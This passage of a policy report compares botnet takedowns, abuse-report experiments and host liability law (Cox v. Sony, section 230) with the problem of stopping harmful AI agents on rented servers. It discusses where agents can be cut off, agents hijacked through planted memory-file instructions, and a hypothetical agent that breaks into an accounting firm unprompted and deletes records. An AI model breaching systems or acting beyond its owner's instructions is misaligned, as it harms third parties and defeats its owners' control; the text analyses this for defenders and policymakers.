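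In April 2021, a module created by German police removed Emotet from infected computers. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) says it did so on all infected devices, but it can only have worked on those that had received the module. In November 2021, the TrickBot botnet began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it had infected. The police had removed Emotet from many victims' computers, but people who still had its code could look for new victims.

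### Operation Endgame, 2024 to 2026: one takedown after another

Operation Endgame is a series of joint police actions that began in May 2024. It mostly targets the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a computer, and its planning allows for malware to return. The first phase led to four arrests and sixteen searches. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* describes the next three major phases, and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) describes the latest.

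| Phase | Main targets | Servers taken down | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | New malware and successors of the 2024 targets | About 300 | 650 domains disabled; warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | One main suspect arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326, including some that private partners handled | 142 domains; 14,971 hacked websites cleaned |
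| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 domains; 681 hacked websites cleaned |

The legal basis varies by country and by target. In the November 2026 phase, the FBI had court authorisation to remove Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Microsoft sued five unnamed defendants over Amadey and StealC and obtained a temporary restraining order. All 200 command domains and IP addresses that Microsoft flagged went offline through court orders, domain seizures, registrations and notices to providers, according to The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026). A host that acts on a notice can take a server offline without a court order.

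The totals in the table measure what the police took, not how much crime they prevented, and some of the malware came back. heise online's *After Operation Endgame* reports that Bumblebee reappeared about four months after the first phase. DanaBot, a target in May 2025, returned after six months with command servers on Tor, a network that hides where a server is, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). These gaps are longer than earlier research would suggest. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews that research and cites a finding that most takedowns have little effect after six weeks.

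The police have adjusted, as their handling of StealC shows. Dutch police have watched continuously for new StealC servers since the June 2026 action, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). By 12 November, they and their partners had taken down another 102, about five a week. This looks more like the daily work of an abuse desk than a single raid. Investigators have also used a seized database to find customers of the Smokeloader botnet, and have arrested some of them.

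### Why some takedowns lasted longer than others

The team that took down Rustock had identified almost every command server before it acted. If it had seized only half of them, the botnet's operators could have used the rest to send the infected machines a new list of addresses. The team prevented this by acting everywhere on the same day, and it also blocked the fallback domains that the operators could have used next.

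Court orders also mattered. The Conficker volunteers could only ask registries for help, and a registry that wanted a court order could delay them while the worm generated new domain names. At Wholesale Internet, anyone who interfered with the marshals risked arrest, and the operators got no warning. The police who took over Emotet had similar powers in several countries at once.

But Emotet still came back. *Marked for Disruption* warns that, generally, operators who escape prosecution can rebuild and may make the next version more resilient. Escaping prosecution cannot be the whole explanation, because Rustock had been silent for six months while Microsoft was still offering $250,000 for information on its operators. With so few cases, it is hard to say how much each condition contributed. Follow-up seems necessary either way, since even a complete seizure leaves the victims' computers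 infected.

### Where an AI agent has a control point

A single agent on a rented server is much easier to stop than a botnet. It depends on one server and usually on one account with a model company. The host can isolate the server, or the model company can revoke the API key, the secret code that identifies the paying account. Either measure is enough, so nobody has to find 96 servers or persuade 110 registries. Stopping agents is harder when there are many of them, or when the model runs on the owner's own machine.

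| Arrangement | Shared control point | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on a VPS, using a model API | The server and the model account | The host or the model company |
| Many agents under one customer's accounts | The hosting account or the API key | The host or the model company |
| One operator's agents under many names at several hosts | Perhaps a server or chat channel that gives them tasks | Whoever runs that server or channel |
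| Agents of unrelated owners with the same faulty software | None, apart from software updates | The developers, if owners install the fix |
| An agent at home with a downloaded model | None outside the home, apart from the internet connection | The access network |

Theactor most like Rustock's would be an operator who uses many names and several hosts. If someone built a botnet out of AI agents, as some people have warned, investigators could look for a common source of instructions and seize or block it. But agents need less supervision than ordinary bots, so an operator could give each one a long task at the start and never contact it again, leaving no command server to find. The agents would still need a model. If they all used the same company's API, that company could do what FireEye did with Rustock, because it can see the prompts and the IP addresses they come from. It could close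 the accounts and tell each host which server to examine. If the agents ran their own models, investigators would not have that source of information.

Faulty software is a different problem, because the owners are unconnected and nobody is directing the harm. Emotet's update system is a better comparison than its command servers. A managed platform could install a fix for all its customers at once, but a VPS host would have to write to each customer and hope they act.

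### Criminal servers and lawful customers

A botnet's operators control the infected computers illegally, and its command server does no legitimate work that a shutdown could interrupt. A judge can therefore let Microsoft seize the server without warning the operators. An AI agent's owner, however, may be a lawful customer with a good explanation for what the agent did. The agent may also answer email or take orders for a shop, and shutting down its server would stop that work too.

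Microsoft ran into this problem in 2014, when a court gave it authority over 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a lawful company whose customers use its domain names to reach their own machines. Criminals also used the service. No-IP's spokeswoman, Natalie Goguen, said Microsoft had never raised its concerns before someone served the order at the chief executive's home at seven in the morning. She told Krebs on Security (2014) that the company's abuse department answers requests within 24 hours. The surprise that had worked against Rustock made little sense against a company willing to act on complaints.

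The hacked websites in Operation Endgame are a better model for hijacked agents. They belonged to restaurants, car repair shops and other ordinary businesses. Police removed the malware, told the owners to change their passwords and left the sites in place. A host could similarly isolate a hijacked agent briefly, help the owner remove whatever the intruder added, and reconnect it.

Repairing an agent would often be harder, though. The police knew which malicious code they were looking for and could remove it from thousands of sites. An agent's harmful addition may be one sentence in a memory file, in plain English, among hundreds that the owner wants to keep. If the model simply made a bad choice, there may be nothing to remove, and the owner will have to change the agent's instructions or take away some of its permissions.

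## Experiments on abuse reports and quarantine

A botnet takedown often leaves the victims' computers infected, as happened with Conficker, and someone then has to persuade the owners to clean them. Outsiders who find an infected machine usually see only its IP address, so they have to reach the owner through the company that connects or hosts it. Several research groups have measured whether these companies and their customers act on abuse reports.

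### Half the infected machines, fifty companies

In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues used a spam trap to find out how many companies would have to cooperate. The trap was an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used. Between 2005 and 2008, machines at 138 million different IP addresses connected to it. Botnets sent 80 to 90% of all spam at the time, so most of these addresses probably belonged to infected machines.

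The researchers matched the addresses with 200 internet providers in 40 countries. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide, and fifty for more than half. The next 150 added only 8 percentage points. Thousands of companies sell internet access, but a government that persuaded these fifty to act would have reached more than half of the addresses. The count is rough, because a home connection's address can change and several machines can share one. The pattern held when the researchers used daily averages or the volume of spam instead.

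Some of these companies did far more than others. Among providers of similar size, the number of infected machines differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Even within the United States or Germany, the difference was at least tenfold. The same 34 providers were among the fifty with the most infected machines in all four years. Providers in one country face the same laws, so van Eeten and colleagues concluded that each was largely free to decide how hard to fight botnets. One provider with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, more than 40,000 customers would be affected.

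These 200 companies were access networks. Hosts have different customers, but some of the experiments below tested them directly.

### Detailed reports and bare ones

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment on websites that spread malware. The public had reported the sites to StopBadware, a non-profit, over two months in autumn 2011. The researchers sent detailed notices about some sites, minimal notices about others, and none about the rest.

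After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. The gap was about the same both times, which suggests that most people who acted because of the notice did so within a day. Minimal notices had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another source did not help either.

The evidence in an abuse report also seems to matter more than who sends it. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes an experiment in which researchers reported websites infected with Asprox malware. Each report came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. The detailed reports increased clean-up, but the researchers found no sign that the sender mattered.

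### Quarantine, email or no notice

Mirai is malware that infects devices such as security cameras and video recorders and uses them for attacks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested three ways of dealing with it at a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider identified customers with infected devices from a daily Shadowserver list. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 of these customers to three groups.

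The provider quarantined the first group, so these customers could reach only 41 web domains, including webmail, online banking and clean-up tools. If they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice with instructions. They could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. The second group got the same information by email only, and the third heard nothing for 14 days.

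| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Almost as many customers got rid of Mirai without an email as with one. Without the third group for comparison, the emails would have looked like a success. Mirai normally disappears when a device restarts, so many infections probably ended because somebody switched a camera off. On the provider's business network, where devices were more likely to stay on, only 58% of customers who got no notice were clean after 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours.

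The percentages correspond to 37 of 40 quarantined customers and 32 of 43 in the group without a notice. The difference is statistically significant, but because the groups were small, the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

Quarantine also made the notice very hard to miss and gave customers a reason to act on it. The trial cannot separate these two effects, but interviews suggest that getting customers' attention was a large part of why quarantine worked. Only 8 of 16 interviewees in the email group remembered receiving the message, while all 18 in the quarantine group remembered receiving and reading theirs. Email can work when it reaches the right person. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), which Çetin and colleagues cite, studied 761,935 infected websites and found that direct notices to the people running them raised the likelihood of clean-up by more than 50%.

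Quarantine was unpopular with some customers. Of another 97 people the provider had quarantined in the months before the trial, 18 said they could not work, 13 complained about the disruption and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. About half of quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. Each call costs the provider money, while much of the benefit of quarantine goes to strangers whom the infected camera would otherwise have attacked. Çetin and colleagues note that only a fraction of internet providers have a quarantine system, and suggest that governments may have to make providers liable.

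### Who complains, and how persistently

Before these experiments, *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long different kinds of harmful website stayed online. These included phishing sites, which imitate a company to steal its customers' passwords; fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive; and "mule" sites, which recruit people to pass on stolen money.

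| Type of site | Who sought its removal | Sites | Mean time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosts, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 hours |
| Phishing on free web hosts, unknown to the company | Not the company | 155 | 114.7 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 hours |
| Mule recruitment | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 hours |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 hours |
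| Illegal pharmacies on hijacked machines | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 hours |

A few long-lived sites raise these averages. More than half of the phishing sites in the first row were gone before the researchers could check them.

The law explains little of this pattern. No statute said what a phishing notice had to contain, and courts were almost never involved, yet hosts removed phishing sites fastest. Child sexual abuse images are illegal in nearly every country, but sites hosting them lasted 30 days on average. Banks sent phishing notices to hosts anywhere in the world, while the British hotline for child abuse images, the Internet Watch Foundation, contacted hosts directly only in Britain, where it expected removal within two days. For sites abroad, it informed the local authorities and left the rest to them, because it believed it had no authority to send notices to foreign hosts.

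The criminals' technology also mattered less than who complained. Some phishing sites used the same rented network of hijacked machines as the pharmacies, with IP addresses that changed constantly. These phishing sites lasted 96 hours on average, and the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long. Banks ignored the mule sites, even though the sites helped criminals launder money stolen from bank customers. A bank that got one removed would have paid for the work, and its competitors would have shared the benefit.

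Complaints were not assigned to these sites at random. The phishing sites that a company missed may have been harder to find, for example, so the complaint may not explain the whole difference between 4 and 115 hours. But the pattern recurs across enough types of site to make a convincing case for Moore and Clayton's main conclusion that harmful sites disappear quickly when someone with a strong reason to complain keeps complaining.

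Providers can also act on persistent complaints that are unfounded. Moore and Clayton describe a 2004 Dutch experiment in which researchers posted an out-of-copyright text from 1871 with ten internet providers and then complained that it infringed copyright. Seven removed the text, taking between three hours and three days. Some had lost the first complaint and acted only after a reminder. The supposed customers never objected, so the experiment does not show how the providers would have handled a dispute.

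### Reports to hosts and registrars in 2025 and 2026

For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries, including eight VPS hosts. Almost all said they would act on evidence of phishing, malware or other abuse in progress. As in the Asprox experiment, logs and other proof mattered more to them than who had sent the report.

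Hosts treated reports of security holes differently. If a customer's software was vulnerable but had not yet been exploited, most hosts forwarded the report and considered the matter closed. VPS hosts did this even when customers had installed the software with the host's own tools. They said that their prices were too low to cover more work and that they received too many tickets. One employee described a unit of about 50 people serving hundreds of thousands of customers. Some hosts also feared liability if they changed a customer's software and broke it. Stivala and colleagues review earlier studies of such reports, which found that recipients fixed only 20 to 30% of the problems on average.

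These are the hosts' own accounts, and the companies that agreed to an interview may be more conscientious than most. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied acted on only a small share of such reports.

A field test with domain registrars found that abuse reports had almost no effect. *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. Those domains stayed active for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains it did not report. *INFERMAL* suggests that registrars may already have known about many of the domains from commercial lists or other people's complaints. That would fit Vasek and Moore's finding that a second notice adds nothing. It would also mean that reporting works well for phishing, but that one more report makes little difference.

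*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of pirated videos on Telegram, offers newer but weaker evidence on the content of reports. Its researchers sent their findings to publishers, who could then ask Telegram to remove the posts. Of the 14 publishers' teams that replied, three wanted only links in future, without supporting evidence. Telegram removed a median of 12.7% of the reported posts for publishers with this preference, and 31.4% for those that valued the evidence. Publishers who wanted more evidence may also have pursued removals harder, so the difference may have little to do with the reports themselves.

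### Exposed AI servers and an experiment nobody has run

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they reported exposed or misbehaving AI agents to hosts and measured the result. The closest work concerns Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. Ollama has no built-in password check, and some common ways of installing it make it reachable from the internet. A stranger who finds an exposed server can delete its model or use it for free.

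Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year from February 2025. They found open Ollama servers at 152,137 IP addresses, including about 16,000 on the last day. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 46.7% of the observations, counting each address once for every day it was open. Linode, Hetzner and Contabo accounted for 19%. So the concentration that van Eeten and colleagues found among access networks also exists among hosting providers, at least for Ollama.

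Owners rarely updated vulnerable servers. The researchers looked at servers running versions of Ollama old enough to have at least one of five known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, owners updated between 0.4% and 2.9% of the affected servers in place. Vulnerable versions still became less common for some flaws, mainly because old servers disappeared and newer ones replaced them. More than a quarter of the addresses were open on only one day. Servers that stayed open for more than six months were much more likely to be on VPS hosts.

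Xu and colleagues recommend that hosts look for open Ollama servers and notify the customers, but they did not test this. A test would need a control group that gets no notices, for the same reason as the Mirai trial. Many of the servers would be gone a week later whether or not anyone had read the host's email.

### From infected cameras to AI agents

If agents are as concentrated as Ollama servers, a dozen hosts could reach a large share of the agents on rented machines. But the spam data suggest that some of these hosts might do a hundred times as much enforcement as others. Owners could also move their agents to the laxer hosts.

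The findings on detailed reports apply well to the first step, convincing the host. When an agent attacks a shop's login page, the shop's server logs contain the kind of proof hosts say they want, and the shop does not need to be well known to convince the host. The second step, repairing the agent, requires information the shop does not have. A malware report can describe the malicious code on a website, but an outsider cannot see which instruction or memory entry led an agent to guess passwords. Including exact times in the report would help, because the owner could check the agent's log to see what it was doing then.

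Moore and Clayton's results suggest that an agent imitating a bank would attract effective complaints, because the bank would pursue it. If an agent cheats a few hundred people out of small sums, each victim has little reason to write to a host more than once. An exposed agent that no one has abused yet has no victims, so a researcher would probably be the one to report it, and the host would probably just forward the report, as hosts do with other security holes.

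Restricting a server is likely to outperform emailing its owner by at least as much for agents as it did for Mirai. Restarting a camera removes Mirai, but an agent keeps its memory on disk and will carry on with the same instructions after a restart, so fewer problems would end without the owner reading the email. Isolating the server stops the agent at once, but the owner would learn of it differently. The quarantined customers saw the notice in their browsers, whereas people don't normally browse the web from a VPS. The owner would notice that the agent had stopped answering and might then look at the host's control panel. An owner who has forgotten the agent might never notice, but losing it would matter little to them.

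Çetin (2019) studied an internet provider that quarantined customers whose servers were not infected but could be misused in DDoS attacks, so at least one company has restricted customers before any harm was proven. A host could restrict an exposed agent less severely. It could block outside connections to the agent's control interface and leave the rest of the server alone, so the agent could keep working.

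The Mirai trial is a poor guide to how agent owners would respond, because none of those customers wanted Mirai. About 40% of the quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, and many could do without a camera for a while. People run agents to get work done, so even the owner of a hijacked agent will want it back online quickly and may restart it after a superficial repair. If the harmful behaviour is profitable, such as sending thousands of unwanted sales messages, the owner may not want to repair anything, and could easily abuse a form that restores service to anyone who claims to have fixed the problem.

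Owners who run a business on the agent would also complain more than people with an infected camera did. One help desk call could cost the host more than a small server brings in each month.

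## Cox v. Sony, 2026: when a US host answers for its customers

After the Mirai trial, Çetin and colleagues suggested that governments might have to make internet providers liable. American record companies had been asking the courts to hold providers liable for one harm, copyright infringement. They won a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox Communications but lost it at the Supreme Court in March 2026.

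Cox v. Sony is a copyright ruling about home internet connections, not rented servers. But it addresses what a company owes third parties once it knows what a customer is doing, and every host faces that question. Lawyers will probably cite it when somebody sues a host over an AI agent.

### 163,000 notices and 32 terminations

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of claimed infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that the labels' agent, MarkMonitor, identified subscribers' accounts by their IP addresses. The subscribers were offering music through BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from each other's computers.

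Cox had a 13-strike policy for subscribers that started with polite requests to stop and ended, in theory, with closing the account. Over the two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, or one for about every 5,000 notices, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

The labels sued in 2018, and a jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from infringement that one has the power to stop, even without knowing about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), copyright owners can claim up to $30,000 per work without proving any financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The jury found that it was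 wilful and awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion. Without wilfulness, the most it could have awarded was about $300 million.

In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious liability finding because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and would have earned the same amount if all its subscribers had stopped infringing. The labels pointed out that the subscribers with the most notices paid more for extra data, but the court replied that people also need data for lawful streaming and games. A host that charges a flat fee for a VPS could make the same argument as Cox.

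But the appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had known which accounts were infringing and had kept serving them for their fees. The court ordered a new trial to recalculate the damages, but both sides appealed to the Supreme Court first. The Supreme Court agreed to review contributory infringement and declined the labels' request to reconsider vicarious liability.

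### The two routes that the Supreme Court left open

The court heard arguments in December 2025 and published its decision, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), on 25 March. All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and that knowing some of them do so is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent in two ways.

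One is inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software. Grokster had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier service that shut down after losing in court. It had not tried to develop filters, and its advertising income grew as people used the software more.

The other way is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Thomas took this test from a 1984 case about Sony's Betamax video recorder, which Sony won because people could lawfully use the machine to record a television programme and watch it later.

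Cox had done neither. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings and suspending some subscribers, however reluctantly.

Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with a buyer after selling a recorder, but an internet provider deals with its subscriber every month and can end the service once it learns what the subscriber is doing. The objection is at least as strong for hosts, which supply a harmful agent with electricity, computing power and a network connection for as long as it runs.

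Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but saw no reason to limit liability to two routes. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, a much older doctrine that covers people who intentionally help someone else commit a wrong. She thought a court could sometimes infer this intent if a provider is substantially certain that harm will follow and carries on anyway.

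Sotomayor thought Cox did not know enough to be liable. A notice identified a household's connection, but the infringer could have been anyone in the family or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served hospitals, university housing and smaller internet providers with thousands of users. A VPS usually has one customer, so a host learns much more from a detailed report about it. A host that kept serving that customer after such a report might be liable under Sotomayor's test, but that knowledge alone would not be enough under the majority's.

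### Why the copyright safe harbour matters less

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields an intermediary that meets set conditions from liability for its customers' acts. Congress created one for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). To qualify, a provider must adopt and reasonably apply a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Hosts must also remove infringing material promptly when a copyright owner reports it. Neither hosts nor access networks have to search for infringement.

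Cox went to trial without this safe harbour because the Fourth Circuit had ruled in an earlier case that Cox did not apply its termination policy reasonably. But the safe harbour is optional. A provider that fails to meet its conditions loses a defence, and the copyright owner still has to prove that the provider is liable. Before March 2026, losing that defence was a serious threat because lower courts could hold a company liable for knowingly continuing to serve an infringer. It was therefore reasonable for providers to terminate some customers to avoid a huge verdict.

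Sotomayor wrote that the majority had consigned the safe harbour to "obsolescence", since access networks now had little liability to fear, whatever they knew about their users. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, head of the US Copyright Office, told senators in May that the decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law". The labels' similar cases have also largely collapsed. *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* (Van der Sar) reports that RCN, an access network, told a court it was defending the last of them.

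Other commentators think this overstates the change. Bercu (2026) argues in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the court did not tell providers to ignore infringement. The law firm Perkins Coie predicts in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* that most companies will keep following the safe harbour rules for extra protection.

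That prediction seems more likely to hold for hosts than for access networks. A host may store the infringing file on its own machines, and Ochoa points out that it could then be directly liable, even without knowledge or intent. A host can also still be vicariously liable. The safe harbour protects it against both kinds of liability.

The Ukrainian host Virtual Systems has already tried and failed to use the Cox decision to escape a judgment. It had advertised some of its servers as "DMCA-Ignored", and the television company DISH accused it of disregarding more than 500 notices about pirated channels. Virtual Systems did not respond to the lawsuit, so DISH won $41.85 million by default in November 2025. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that a judge in Seattle refused to reopen the case. The judge noted that Cox had not changed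 the law on vicarious liability, and vicarious liability alone was enough to support the judgment. The host's lawyer said that a Seattle data centre had evicted it after DISH presented the court's order, so the order reached the host through a supplier, as it did with Pricewert.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two other rulings that also limit the decision's reach. In one, a photographer had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about specific pictures, and the company allegedly ignored them all. A California court let the case continue because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. In the other, authors accused the chip company NVIDIA of giving customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that its AI toolkit had many lawful uses, but the authors had objected only to the scripts, and the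 court found it plausible that these had no other purpose.

Both rulings came before trial, when courts assume the accusations are true, so neither company has been found liable. The Twitter ruling fits poorly with the Supreme Court's view that a failure to act does not prove intent, and other courts may not follow it. If they do, a host that sends a few warnings will be in a much better legal position than one that does nothing, even if the warnings rarely stop anyone.

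### The rules for other kinds of harm

Courts will decide most cases about harmful agents under rules other than copyright law, including cases where an agent sends threats, defrauds people or breaks into a server.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), protects online services in two ways. First, courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a customer's agent publishes a false accusation on its website, the person it accused can sue the customer but generally not the host, even if the host ignored a complaint. Second, a service is not liable for restricting access, in good faith, to material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The host can therefore decide whether to leave such material online. Neither protection applies to copyright, so Cox could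 not use them.

Courts have recently limited the legal protection for hosting. *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025) describes a case in which boys accused X of refusing to remove sexual videos of them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that section 230 blocked their claim that X had knowingly benefited from sex trafficking, but not their claims that X had been negligent and had designed its reporting system badly. The boys still have to prove those claims. If other courts agree, a host whose abuse form doesn't work could face a similar lawsuit.

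In August 2026, the same appeals court decided that section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. Under the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a company can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case on section 230 grounds. The digital rights group EFF objects that the court had promised websites protection from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability in an earlier ruling. For a host that rents out servers for a few euros a month, legal fees could be a serious threat even in cases it would eventually win.

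The Supreme Court considered aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services and had done too little to stop it. The court ruled unanimously for the companies because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and they had treated the group much as they treated everyone else. The court did not rule out that some other law might sometimes require a company to cut off a customer.

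Negligence is the most obvious candidate for such a law, because it does not require intent. The victim has to show that the host had a duty to take care, failed to do so and caused damage as a result. The duty is difficult to establish, because American courts do not usually make one person responsible for controlling another unless they have a special relationship, such as that between an employer and an employee. A host has no such authority over its customers, but it can switch off their servers, and it is unclear whether that is enough to create a duty. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are common after a break-in.

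Congress could settle the matter but has not. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. AI companies had meanwhile disclosed that agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing.

### An agent breaks into an accounting firm

Suppose an American customer rents a VPS from an American host and installs an agent on it. On Monday, the agent breaks into an accounting firm's server and copies client files. The firm sends the host a report that day and another on Wednesday, both with log lines and exact times. The host's software opens two tickets, but nobody reads them. On Friday, the agent returns and deletes the firm's records, which cost $200,000 to restore.

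The firm's complaint is about the break-in, so neither Cox nor the copyright safe harbour applies directly. If the customer ordered the attack, the firm can sue them under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the customer may have signed up under a false name or have no money, so the firm's lawyers will probably consider suing the host too.

A claim for aiding and abetting would probably fail. The host gave this customer the same service it gave everyone else, and leaving tickets unread is careless but does not show an intention to help. The firm's case would be stronger if an employee had read both reports and decided to keep the customer to collect the rent. It would be weaker if the customer had given the agent a harmless task and the agent had broken in on its own, because the customer might then have committed no intentional wrong for the host to assist.

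The host might also argue that section 230 protects it, because the commands that broke into the server were information from someone else. The firm would answer that it is suing over an intrusion, not over anything the host published. The firm's argument looks stronger, but courts have applied section 230 to many claims that have little to do with publishing in the everyday sense.

Negligence is the firm's best chance. The host had detailed warnings about one server and could have isolated it within minutes. It had four days to act before the agent came back, while other hosts give customers 24 hours to respond to a complaint. But the claim fails if the court decides that the host owed no duty to a stranger.

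Even if the firm wins, it may not recover all its losses. The agent copied the client files before the firm sent its first report, so the host cannot have caused that theft by ignoring the reports. It would be responsible at most for the damage on Friday.

### The same break-in when the host sold the agent

Suppose the facts are the same, except that the host itself sold the agent preinstalled and advertised it, as several hosts began to do in 2026.

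The advertising would matter only if it encouraged break-ins. Advertising an assistant that sorts email doesn't promote hacking, just as Cox's advertisements for fast internet didn't promote piracy. If the host had promised an agent that could get past any login page, the case would be much more like Grokster. The NVIDIA ruling also suggests that the firm should examine the agent's parts separately, because a preinstalled add-on for trying stolen passwords may have no lawful uses even though an email assistant has many. These are copyright cases, though, so a court would use them only as analogies.

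The negligence claim changes more, because the host chose the agent's permissions and default settings and now has to answer for them. If a stranger hijacked the agent through a control interface the host had left open to the internet, the firm could argue that the host had supplied an unsafe product, without having to show that the host should have controlled its customer. The host might then be liable for Monday's theft as well, since its mistake came before the first report.

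Preinstallation matters less if the customer ordered the attack, because the customer could have installed the same software. Liability is least certain when nobody ordered the attack and the model made a bad choice. A court would have to decide whether a seller is responsible for the choices of a model that another company trained, and how to divide the blame among the seller, that company and the agent's developers. The firm might also sue under product liability law, which in many states can apply to a defective product even if the seller was careful. Courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

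Section 230 would protect this host less reliably. It covers information that somebody else provided, and a host that wrote part of the agent's instructions provided some of the information itself.

### Would liability make hosts act?

Cox's own records are a good argument for liability. The company closed hundreds of thousands of accounts when subscribers did not pay, so it knew how to disconnect people, but it rarely did so when the losses fell on record companies. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied also did little about abuse that didn't threaten its own business. The ABA Journal quotes the labels' trade association as saying that copyright law must protect creators "to be effective". The accounting firm could make much the same argument for protecting its records, and it has less money than Sony to pursue the person responsible.

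Liability could also make hosts far too cautious. In the example above, a $200,000 judgment would equal a year's rent from more than 3,000 small servers at four euros a month. Keeping one suspicious customer is not worth that risk, so a sensible host would cut off almost anyone who attracted a complaint. This is realistic, since most of the providers in the Dutch copyright experiment gave in to an unfounded complaint. A business that relies on an agent to take orders would lose more from a mistaken shutdown than the host would, and its contract may let the host suspend it without compensation.

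A rule based on knowledge can also discourage hosts from looking for problems. If a host scans its network for exposed agents, it may find thousands and then have to act on them or explain later why it did not. It can avoid this by never scanning, since it can then truthfully say that it did not know. The copyright safe harbour has the same weakness, because it requires providers to act on specific infringements they know about but not to look for them.

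Congress could reduce these problems by making hosts liable only if they ignore a detailed report about a particular server, and by treating brief isolation of that server as a sufficient response. Isolation would have stopped the agent before Friday without closing the customer's account. Hosts would not have to monitor anyone, and problems they found through their own scans would not make them liable. People could still send false reports, so customers would need a quick way to challenge them, and there would need to be a penalty for deliberately sending one.

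Perlmutter mentioned another option for copyright, a "no-fault" injunction. A court would order the provider to act without finding it at fault, so nobody would have to prove what the provider knew or intended. A judge would also examine the evidence before a customer lost service. But the accounting firm would have had to find a lawyer and get an order within four days, and many victims of a small agent's mistakes could not afford to go to court.

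## The EU Digital Services Act: notice, action and no general monitoring

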